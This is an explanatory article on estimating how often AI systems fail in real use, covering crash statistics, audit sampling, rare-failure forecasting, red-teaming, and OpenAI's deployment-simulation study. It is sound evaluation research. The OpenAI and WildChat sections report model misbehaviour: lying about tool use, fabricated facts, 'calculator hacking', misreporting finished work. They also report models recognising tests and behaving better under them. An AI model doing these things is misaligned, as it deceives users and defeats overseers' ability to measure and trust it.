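Robotaxi companies have since collected much of this mileage by carrying passengers. Waymo soon had enough miles to compare injury rates, because a large improvement takes far fewer miles to detect than a 20% one. After 7.1 million miles, its rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80% below the human benchmark, according to research summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). After 25.3 million miles, insurance data showed 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted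 Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body of American car insurers, published an independent comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. Waymo had 1.28 crashes serious enough to report to the police per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The Waymo rate is based on 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. If we treat the human rate as exact, the 68% reduction has a 95% interval of about 60% to 76%.

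Waymo had driven over 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. The difference is 55 crashes, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, which implies that Waymo had about 3, against a human benchmark of about 58. Even with so few crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. But the benchmark is itself an estimate, and Waymo has to adjust it for injury crashes that human drivers never report.

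Deaths alone are still too rare to analyse. At the 2013 human rate, there would be about three in 271 million miles. *Data*, an Arizona news article, reports that federal records for June 2025 to May 2026 include one death in a crash involving a Waymo car. A motorcyclist ran into the back of the car, fell, and was hit by another vehicle, whose driver fled. Even if this were the only death in all of Waymo's driving, the 95% interval would run from 0.01 to 2.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which includes the human rate. Waymo added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would reach 11 billion miles in a little over 50 years.

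These calculations ignore everything engineers know about a car before it drives. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list about system safety, argues for counting this earlier evidence, but adds that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it. Suppose the assistant's dangerous failures occur either once in a million answers or once in 10 million, and its engineers are 90% sure of the lower rate. A million answers without a failure raise their confidence to 96%. Engineers who were only 50% sure would need about 3.4 million failure-free answers to reach the same confidence. Someone who doubts the engineers' starting figure therefore has little reason to accept the final one.

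### Checking the riskiest answers

An operator can find rare failures with far fewer checks by sampling more heavily where a risk score is high. Suppose a classifier puts 1% of the assistant's answers, or 100,000 a month, in a high-risk group that contains eight of the ten failures. Auditors would need to check about 37,000 random answers from that group to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, compared with 3 million from the whole log. If they read the whole group and make no mistakes, they find all eight.

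The other two failures are among 9.9 million answers with low scores. If auditors check 2,000 of those answers and find no failures, there could still be nearly 15,000 failures a month in the whole group, by the rule of three. The operator can then say only that the total is between 8 and about 15,000. Weighting doesn't help, because the sample contains no low-scoring failure to weight. A better score would move more failures into the group that auditors read, but the operator could not tell from these results how many the score still missed.

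An AI judge that reads all 10 million answers has the same limitation. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, it would flag about nine of the ten failures, along with about 10,000 correct answers. People could check the flagged answers in about 830 hours. But nobody could measure the judge's sensitivity to this kind of failure without a collection of known examples.

### Forecasting from the extremes of a smaller test

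*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, developed mostly by researchers at Anthropic, for estimating the risk of failures that a test may never show. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so the method uses each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that one answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 looks safe in a single run, but its p is 0.1%. A test can therefore measure how likely each query is to cause a failure, even if every query passes on the first try.

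The method converts each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. It then assumes that, among the riskiest queries, the share of queries S that score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S = aψ + b

This assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, and holds if the scores have a tail like that of the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −ln p for the riskiest query by the same factor.

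Suppose a test has 1,000 queries. The riskiest has a p of 0.1%, and the tenth-riskiest has a p of 0.01%, which is roughly the highest p one would expect among 100 queries. Going from 100 to 1,000 queries therefore lowers −ln p for the riskiest query from 9.2 to 6.9, a reduction of a quarter. If each further tenfold increase lowers it by another quarter, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a p of about 0.6%, the riskiest of 100,000 about 2%, and the riskiest of a million about 5%.

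The same line also gives the share of queries whose risk of failure is above any chosen level, and the chance of at least one failure overall. That chance can be high even if no single query is risky. With 10 million queries, each with a one-in-10-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average miss was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler model, which assumes normally distributed scores, missed by a factor of about 250 on average and underestimated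 the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure, which is closer to what an operator wants to know, missed by a factor of about 20 when they used 1,000 queries.

A forecast that can be wrong by a factor of 20 is useful for deciding whether a failure is likely to happen during a month of real use, but it is a poor basis for a published error rate.

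Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which researchers with access to the model's internal probabilities can calculate directly. An operator without that access has to generate many answers to each query and have them judged. Measuring a p of 0.01% takes tens of thousands of answers per query, and a judge with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would make a harmless query appear to have a p of 0.1%, ten times the p being measured. A smaller experiment used repeated answers, generally 100 per query, and its forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest query would have a p above 50%.

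The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. Jones and colleagues note that attackers may change their queries in response to the model and users may find new uses for it. They tested the method only for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test. The assistant's 10 million monthly answers are 10,000 times as many as 1,000 test queries, so its operator would need at least 10,000 test queries to stay within the tested range.

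### Incident reports as a lower bound

Reports of actual harm can be counted without sampling. If staff confirm four dangerous answers among a month's complaints, the assistant gave at least four that month, or at least 0.4 per million. Because the monthly count varies by chance, the lower 95% limit for the long-run rate is only about 0.14 per million.

The operator shouldn't divide the four by the 5% reporting rate for ordinary errors, because people may be more likely to report a dangerous answer, or may never learn that it caused the harm. Even car crashes, which are hard to miss, often go unreported. The IIHS estimates that the police never learn of half of all crashes involving human drivers and a third of those with injuries, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*.

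The number of reported failures is a lower bound on the true number only after someone has checked the reports. The IIHS researchers reviewed 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles and had to remove duplicates and cases without a collision. US rules required companies to report even very minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. Only 22% of the 736 would probably have been reported to the police if a human had been driving.

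The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company supplied its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, which lets it cover every company that files reports. This comparison can show that a type of crash makes up a smaller share of robotaxi crashes than of human drivers' crashes, but it doesn't give a crash rate for either group.

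### Why a search doesn't give a rate

Operators also look for rare failures on purpose. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail, and adversarial benchmarks collect the kinds of prompts that work. One success proves that the failure is possible. But if a red team gets an assistant to give dangerous advice with 40 of 500 prompts, the 8% rate reflects the team's skill and persistence. It doesn't show how often the assistant gives dangerous advice in ordinary use, because users might send prompts like those 40 every day or never.

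When a team searches for failures, it chooses each prompt based on the result of the last one, and nobody knows how likely a user was to send it, so weighting can't turn the results into a failure rate. Jones and colleagues write that an optimiser may find a failure too rare ever to occur in practice, or miss a common one because it searched the wrong kind of prompt.

Searching for failures also creates false patterns, because a team that tries enough explanations for what the failures have in common will find one that fits by chance. Statistical methods can control this risk, but they test whether a weakness exists and don't measure how often it occurs in real use.

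### JANUS: comparing patterns with shuffled decoys

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) presents a procedure called JANUS for checking suspected error patterns. The auditor first lists yes-or-no properties of the test questions, such as whether a question is long, and splits the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each property, JANUS calculates the difference in error rate between questions that have it and questions that don't. It then makes decoys by randomly shuffling the yes and no labels among the discovery questions, so any difference in error rate for a decoy is due to chance.

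JANUS sets a threshold for the size of the difference by comparing how many real properties and how many decoys exceed it. With L real properties and K decoys, of which R and D exceed the threshold, the estimated share of false findings is

(L/K) × D / R

and JANUS picks the lowest threshold that keeps this at or below 10%. With ten properties and 200 decoys, for example, six properties can pass together if no more than 12 decoys do. Each of the six then has to show a difference in the same direction, of at least 10 percentage points, on the holdout questions.

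Repantis and colleagues first tried this on 160 questions that required Claude Haiku 4.5 to look up codes in linked tables. They had made some questions harder by requiring a chain of three lookups. JANUS confirmed six of ten properties, five of them related to these long chains. The model got 65% of the long-chain questions wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others.

JANUS confirmed nothing on samples from two public benchmarks. SliceLine, a tool that searches for groups with many errors, found groups with error rates of 55% to 57% on one benchmark and 85% to 93% on the other. Because the search picked these groups for their high error rates, the rates alone don't establish that the groups are real weaknesses. In a separate analysis of the second benchmark, the only property that passed the decoy check had a difference of 36 points on the discovery questions but only 5 on the holdout questions.

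The absence of confirmed patterns is weak evidence that none exist. In simulations with samples of this size, JANUS confirmed real differences of 5 to 15 points in fewer than 10% of runs. It reached a confirmation rate of roughly 80% only when the difference was about 36 points, or 46 with the settings for the second benchmark.

JANUS also doesn't guarantee a limit on the share of false findings. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses at once, selected the same six properties as JANUS and also found nothing on the public benchmarks. When the researchers shuffled the errors so that no pattern was real, JANUS with its holdout check confirmed at least one false pattern in 8.5% of runs on the second benchmark's data, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg with the same check. An operator would therefore do better to use Benjamini–Hochberg with a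 holdout set.

The auditor needs many failures to compare. In the three tests, the model got between 36% and 51% of the questions wrong. A random sample of the assistant's answers would not contain enough one-in-a-million failures, but a set of red-team prompts might.

### Adaptive auditing: betting against the system

JANUS requires the auditor to fix the list of properties in advance. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, let the auditor choose each case based on earlier results and stop at any time. With ordinary significance tests, an auditor who keeps checking until the result is significant will eventually find an apparent weakness in any system.

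The method tests two opposing hypotheses. The first is that the system has no weak group, meaning every group of inputs above a minimum size meets a target accuracy. The second is that the auditor's search will settle on a weak group within an agreed number of cases. Rejecting the first shows that a weak group exists, while rejecting the second means that the system has passed this auditor's search.

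To test the first hypothesis, that the system has no weak group, the auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each case. Suppose the target accuracy is 90%, and she draws a random case from a group where she suspects the system is right only 70% of the time. A wrong answer multiplies her stake by 0.30/0.10 = 3, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.70/0.90 = 0.78. If the group's accuracy is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 = 1, so she can't expect to gain. If the hypothesis is true, her stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, whichever groups she chooses and whenever she stops. Four wrong answers and four right ones bring it to about 30, which is enough to reject the hypothesis.

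The second hypothesis takes longer to test. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reject it before the auditor has checked the agreed number of cases, because she might still find a weak group. After that, a similar bet wins if the cases she selects keep turning out right.

In one experiment, a simulated system that answered science questions was given a weakness in chemistry. Adaptive searches detected the weakness far more often than sampling plans fixed in advance, which often missed it and passed the system. An auditor who already knew which group of questions the system was weak on could prove the weakness with 15 to 25 cases.

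The second experiment was an audit of a language model that extracts social information, such as whether a patient has stable housing, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. With a target of 83%, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the worst categories, and the best version of the method needed fewer notes than any alternative that wasn't given those categories in advance.

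The experiments covered only weak groups that make up at least 5% of inputs, which for the assistant is 500,000 answers a month. Even if all ten dangerous failures fell into one such group, the group's accuracy would still be 99.998%, and it would pass the audit. The minimum size can be lower, but smaller groups are harder to find. The auditor also has to draw cases at random within each group, so a red team's handwritten prompts don't automatically qualify. A weak auditor will pass almost anything, so how much a pass shows depends on how good the search was.

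### Setting a limit and testing the causes

If auditors have never found a particular severe failure in a random sample, the operator should report an upper bound on how often it occurs instead of an estimate of zero. If auditors found no dangerous answers in a year of monthly samples, 24,000 answers in all, and the assistant hadn't changed during that year, the bound would fall from 15,000 dangerous answers a month to 1,250, which is still too high to be reassuring when the advice could kill someone.

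The operator can get a much tighter upper bound by testing the conditions that cause a failure. Suppose a red team discovers that the assistant sometimes gives lethal advice about mixing cleaning products, and engineers fix the problem. A search of the log shows that users ask about mixing these products 5,000 times a month. If auditors check a random sample of 1,500 new answers and find no dangerous ones, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.2%, or ten a month. A sample from the whole log would need 3 million answers without a failure to support the same bound. The operator can also write several thousand test questions about mixing cleaning products and run them before each release.

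Kalra and Paddock recommended a similar approach for cars, including simulations and tests of particular scenarios, and warned that some uncertainty would remain. The bound of ten a month applies only to the questions about cleaning products that the log search finds. Every other known cause needs its own test, and for causes nobody has thought of, the operator still has only the bound of 1,250 a month.

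## How well benchmarks predict the error rates found in real use

Testing a new version of the assistant on several thousand questions about cleaning products measures how often it fails on those questions. To find out how well that rate predicts failures after release, someone has to measure the same system by the same rule in the test and in use. Few organisations can do this, because it takes an unreleased model, a log of real conversations and a way to mark the answers in the test and the log. OpenAI has all three, and in June 2026 it published a comparison covering several of ChatGPT's models.

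### Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replaced invented test questions with conversations that users had held with the previous model. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from the recent log, and keep each conversation up to that message.
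2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies with software for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the marking instructions for each kind, and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, mark a sample of the new model's real replies with the same instructions and compare the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. Its rates do not cover business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files or users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data.

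Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content or conduct that OpenAI forbids, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5.4's rates in real use ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, all much lower than the assistant's 2% error rate. The categories don't include ordinary factual mistakes, since "fabricated facts" covers only statements that the model's reasoning shows it had grounds to doubt.

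### Forecasting which way a rate will move

OpenAI's usual test before a release, called Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Failure rates on these prompts are far higher than in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 produced forbidden sexual content in response to 6.7% of the relevant prompts, but in 0.11% of replies in ordinary use. Developers can still use the test to forecast whether failures will rise or fall. If the new model fails on more of the prompts than the old one did, they expect more failures after release.

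Both methods give forecasts for nine categories of forbidden content in each of three releases, or 27 cases in total. In 13 of these cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts in 7.

Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties in the extremism category, where the measured failure rate was 0.0% for every model. Counting ties as misses is fair, because a test that no model fails is useless for forecasting. But without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts score 7 out of 10.

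In the 14 cases where the rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, little better than a coin toss. Developers don't know before a release which rates will change by more than that, so they can only go by the size of the forecast change. According to the rounded rates in the paper, the simulation forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10 of them, so a large forecast change is still a useful warning.

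### Forecasting the rate itself

Developers can also forecast how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur by simulating deployment before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 2%, a forecast off by that much would be 3% or 1.3%, and half of the forecasts were further off. A random audit of 2,000 answers is considerably more precise, but it can't be done until the system is in use.

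The forecasts for GPT-5.4 included some very good ones and some very bad ones. These are rates per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

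Williams and colleagues registered their statistical tests before looking at GPT-5.4's real rates. Their main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the simplest forecast, that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The results did not support this. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). If the two forecasts were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time.

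The researchers explain that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so a forecast of no change is hard to beat. Of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 8. This is a weak defence, because selecting the categories that changed removes the cases in which the no-change forecast is right. The forecast for lying about tools is better evidence for the method, because nobody could have predicted the threefold rise using only the previous model's rate.

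The simulation's advantage over difficult prompts was also slight. To get a rate from the prompts, the researchers fitted a line for each category relating earlier models' test results to their real rates. The simulation was closer in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The p-value was 0.13 for the forecasts made before release and fell to 0.006 after the researchers improved their software, which they did before seeing the real rates. It rose to 0.047 when they corrected a mistake that had made the difficult prompts look worse. Because they made this correction after seeing the results, they don't treat the final value as confirmation.

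The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the success rates of 92% and 54% for predicting the direction of change, but omits that the forecasts failed to beat a baseline that assumes no change. Its readers would probably expect much better forecasts than the study produced.

### Why some forecasts were far off

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The real rate for GPT-5.4 was 21 times the forecast. At the assistant's volume, the operator would have expected 170 cases a month and seen 3,520. A forecast that assumed no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

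A forecast can fail because users start to ask different things or because the replay differs from the real service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own period of use. This removed the effect of changing questions, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the replay. Differences between the replay and the real service accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

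The team suspects the main fault was that it generated replies with different software from the live service, which it has since fixed. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search may return different results a month later, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict.

For coding agents, the researchers therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI staff. Another model then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, once the simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool use. Misbehaviour rates in replays with GPT-5.4 were also close to its real rates, although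 reproducing the behaviour of a model already in use is easier than forecasting that of a new one.

Changes in what users ask caused smaller prediction errors. A single model's rates often varied more from week to week than between models, though OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks. The researchers drew conversations from the previous model's whole period of use and now think the most recent ones would have been better.

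OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, which for the assistant would be 50 answers a month. The limit is higher for misbehaviour that nobody has thought to list. The search for these new kinds was designed to rule out only those that occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, or 300 a month, and even that assumes it catches every kind that appears at least ten times. It found no new kinds in GPT-5.4's real conversations. It did find calculator hacking in the simulation for GPT-5.1, the model in which that behaviour first appeared, but finding one fairly common behaviour is little evidence of how much the search would miss.

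### The same judge on both sides

GPT-5 graded both the simulated and the real replies. The study therefore tests whether replayed conversations are better inputs than difficult prompts, but it can't show whether the measured rates agree with a human audit. If GPT-5 missed half of all lies, it would halve both the forecast and the rate measured in real use, and the forecast would look just as accurate.

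False alarms can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose a kind of lie occurs in 2 of every 100,000 simulated replies and 40 of every 100,000 real ones. If the judge also wrongly marks 10 honest replies per 100,000 in both samples, it will report rates of 12 and 50. The forecast is too low by a factor of 20 but appears to be too low by a factor of about four.

OpenAI had validated its judges for earlier safety reports, so large errors of this kind may be uncommon. Correcting the judge's totals with human labels from a weighted sample would remove the doubt.

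### Models that recognise a test

Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as a test, which matters because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will appear safer than it is. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. They used separate copies of the model to classify the transcripts, and monitors to read the model's written reasoning.

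| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that GPT-5.2 classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Replies whose reasoning mentions being tested for alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in tests of deception and cheating, 0% in tests of ability |
| Replies whose reasoning considers how the model is overseen or scored | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8% to 76% |

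The figures of 99% to 100% don't by themselves show that test results are wrong. They cover tests such as a mathematics competition and a set of programming problems, which the model identified as tests from obvious signs such as exam-style wording. Recognizing that a problem comes from an exam is unlikely to make the model answer it incorrectly. The false positives in real use have a similar explanation, since most came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

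The other two measures are more worrying for tests of honesty. In the tests designed to tempt the model into scheming, it mentioned being tested in more than a quarter of its replies, and the monitors judged that thoughts of being tested influenced its decisions far more than in real use. Suppose a model deceives users in 1% of replies when it doesn't suspect a test and in 0.2% when it does. A test that it always recognises will give a rate of 0.2%, while a simulation in which it suspects a test 5% of the time will give 0.96%, close to the true rate of 1%.

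### WildChat, a substitute for outsiders

Only the company that runs a chatbot has its private conversations, so outsiders need another source. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose participants got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting their conversations be published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The average forecast of how often a model would misbehave in real use was off by a factor of 2.44, versus 1.75 with OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

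*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion post, covers a larger set of models, with five models and 19 categories. 95% of its forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outsider could use such forecasts to tell a common failure from a rare one, but not to estimate the number of failures a month.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for the misalignment categories, most of which involve deception, from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The increase was largest for concealed uncertainty, where the reasoning is often the only evidence that the model had doubts.

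WildChat did badly on the behaviour of agents, which use tools and work through long tasks. For six such categories, including lying about tools and misreporting finished work, Sheahan and Carroll give errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. That is hard to reconcile with their average of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. The higher figure may come from unadjusted rates, where a count near zero can produce an enormous ratio. WildChat's short conversations explain the weakness. About two-thirds of those sampled had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

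Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because the WildChat prompts reveal serious risks or because Petri's scores mostly reflect everyday faults. An OpenAI model judged the replies, which may have favoured OpenAI's models, and they couldn't check this because they didn't have real failure rates for the other companies' models.

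### Code that passes its tests but not its review

A benchmark can also define an error differently from the people who use the system. SWE-bench Verified relies on automated tests, while a software project's maintainers also care whether code is readable and leaves other features intact. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had maintainers judge the same code that the tests had marked (METR, 2026).

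Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They saw only code that had passed the tests and didn't know who had written it. METR mixed in 47 changes that human programmers had written and the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, which would mean an error rate of 32% for code that their own projects had already accepted.

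METR used this result to adjust the models' scores. If maintainers approve 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 34/68 = 50%. After the adjustment, the models' average success rate was 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the tests, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

Dividing by 68% is the same as applying Rogan and Gladen's correction with a specificity of 68% and a sensitivity of 100%, which assumes that maintainers never approve bad code. If they approve 10% of it, the true success rate in the example is (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10) = 41%, and the gap is larger than METR estimates. The 68% is also uncertain because it is based on only 47 changes. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, so the adjusted score of 50% could be from 43% to 63% for this reason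 alone. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject all code that failed the tests. In a small check, maintainers would have accepted such code for only one of 27 problems. OpenAI's audit found faulty tests for far more problems, but neither set of problems was a random sample. One in 27 is also compatible with a true rate as high as 18%.

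Some of the rejected code didn't fix the problem or broke something else. In other cases the maintainers objected to the style, which a user would never notice. The gap reflects the maintainers' stricter standard as well as faults that the tests missed. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after a review. METR thinks better instructions could have prevented many of the rejections.

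The adjusted gap was 18 points for one project, 23 for another and 43 for the third, so no fixed deduction from a test score gives the maintainers' approval rate for every project. The models may also rank differently when maintainers judge their work. METR estimated how long a task, measured in human working time, each model could complete with a 50% success rate. GPT-5 was ahead of the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet when success meant passing the tests (39 minutes against 31) but behind when it meant maintainers' approval (2 minutes against 6). These estimates are rough, but maintainers did find GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

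Few programmers get as careful a review as METR's maintainers gave. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) followed developers as they gained and lost access to Claude Fable 5, a stronger model. The model's share of their proposed changes fell from 82% to under 1% and then recovered to about 30%, but the share of changes accepted into the projects stayed flat. In 95% of 2,019 sampled cases, the person who proposed a change also accepted it, usually within half an hour. The acceptance rate therefore can't confirm or refute a benchmark, because hardly anyone was checking for errors.

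### Good medical advice and wrong decisions

Even a correct answer can fail if the user asks the wrong question or misunderstands the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in February 2026, measured how much this matters. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

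The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
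|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Participants who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action and worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

Information got lost at two points in the conversations. Participants often left out symptoms, and the first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their scores when they had the full scenario. Participants then often failed to pick it out. Even if everyone who named a relevant condition got it from the model, only about half of those who had seen one included it in their answer. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation,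 and only about a third of these were relevant.

Auditors reading the models' replies would have found the second problem only if they also knew what the participants decided. The models failed to mention a relevant condition in about 30% of conversations, but the failure rate was over 65% when measured by the participants' final answers. An operator writing the rule for counting errors therefore has to choose whether to measure the software's replies or the results people get from using it.

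Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with participants' success on the matching scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the benchmark questions while participants using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. Having a language model play the patient didn't help much either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to the participants' results.

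The trial has limits as a guide to real use. The participants weren't ill, and someone with a real headache may describe it better or worse than someone who has read about it. The scoring rule counted an answer as right if it included any relevant condition, so some of the models' advantage may come from giving longer lists. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions or explain themselves more clearly. Testing this would require a new trial, because higher exam scores did not predict success with users in this one. In a University of Oxford announcement (2026), Adam Mahdi, one of the study's senior researchers, compared such trials to the clinical trials that new medicines have to pass.

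### Converting a test result into a rate for real use

These studies show that a benchmark can give a wrong estimate of the error rate in real use because of its questions, its definition of an error, or the absence of users. Reweighting a benchmark to match the real mix of questions only partly corrects the error that comes from its questions. These problems can also add up. A chatbot could do worse on real questions than on test questions, an expert might reject some of the answers marked correct, and readers might then misunderstand the rest.

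OpenAI's baseline measured the gap once and applied it as a correction to later test results, converting results on difficult prompts into forecasts of real rates. This worked well for some categories but not for others. For harassment it forecast 47.6 cases per 100,000 replies, closer to the real 63.4 than the simulation's 36.5. For help with non-violent crime it forecast 0.7, and the real rate was 11.4. The line for each category was based on only three earlier models, and GPT-5.4 failed on none of the non-violent crime prompts, so that forecast had very little data behind it.

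The assistant's operator could avoid much of this uncertainty by running the new version on a random 2,000 of last month's questions and having its usual auditors check the answers under the usual written rule. If they find 60 wrong answers, compared with 40 for the old version, the operator can forecast a 3% error rate for the new version, based on real questions and the same definition of an error as its monthly audit. For medical questions, the operator would also need to watch people use the assistant and record what they decide to do.

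## Repeating the measurement, reporting it and letting outsiders check it

An audit in March measures the error rate for that month's users, their questions and the version of the assistant that answered them. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists what can change afterwards: the prompts people send, the model, the documents it retrieves, the tools it uses, users' feedback and the policy on refusals. New users alone can raise the rate if they ask more hard questions. The measured rate can also rise while the true rate stays at 2%, if the operator rewrites its rule for counting errors or hires stricter auditors.

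How often to repeat an audit is an open question. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues ran asked whether audits should follow a fixed schedule or respond to events. The assistant's operator can do both, with a monthly audit to catch gradual changes and an extra one after each new model, prompt or tool. Many operators have no monitoring plan. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

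### Telling a real change from noise

Suppose the operator wants to notice if the error rate rises from 2% to 3%, which would add 100,000 wrong answers a month. To compare two periods, it needs this many answers from each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

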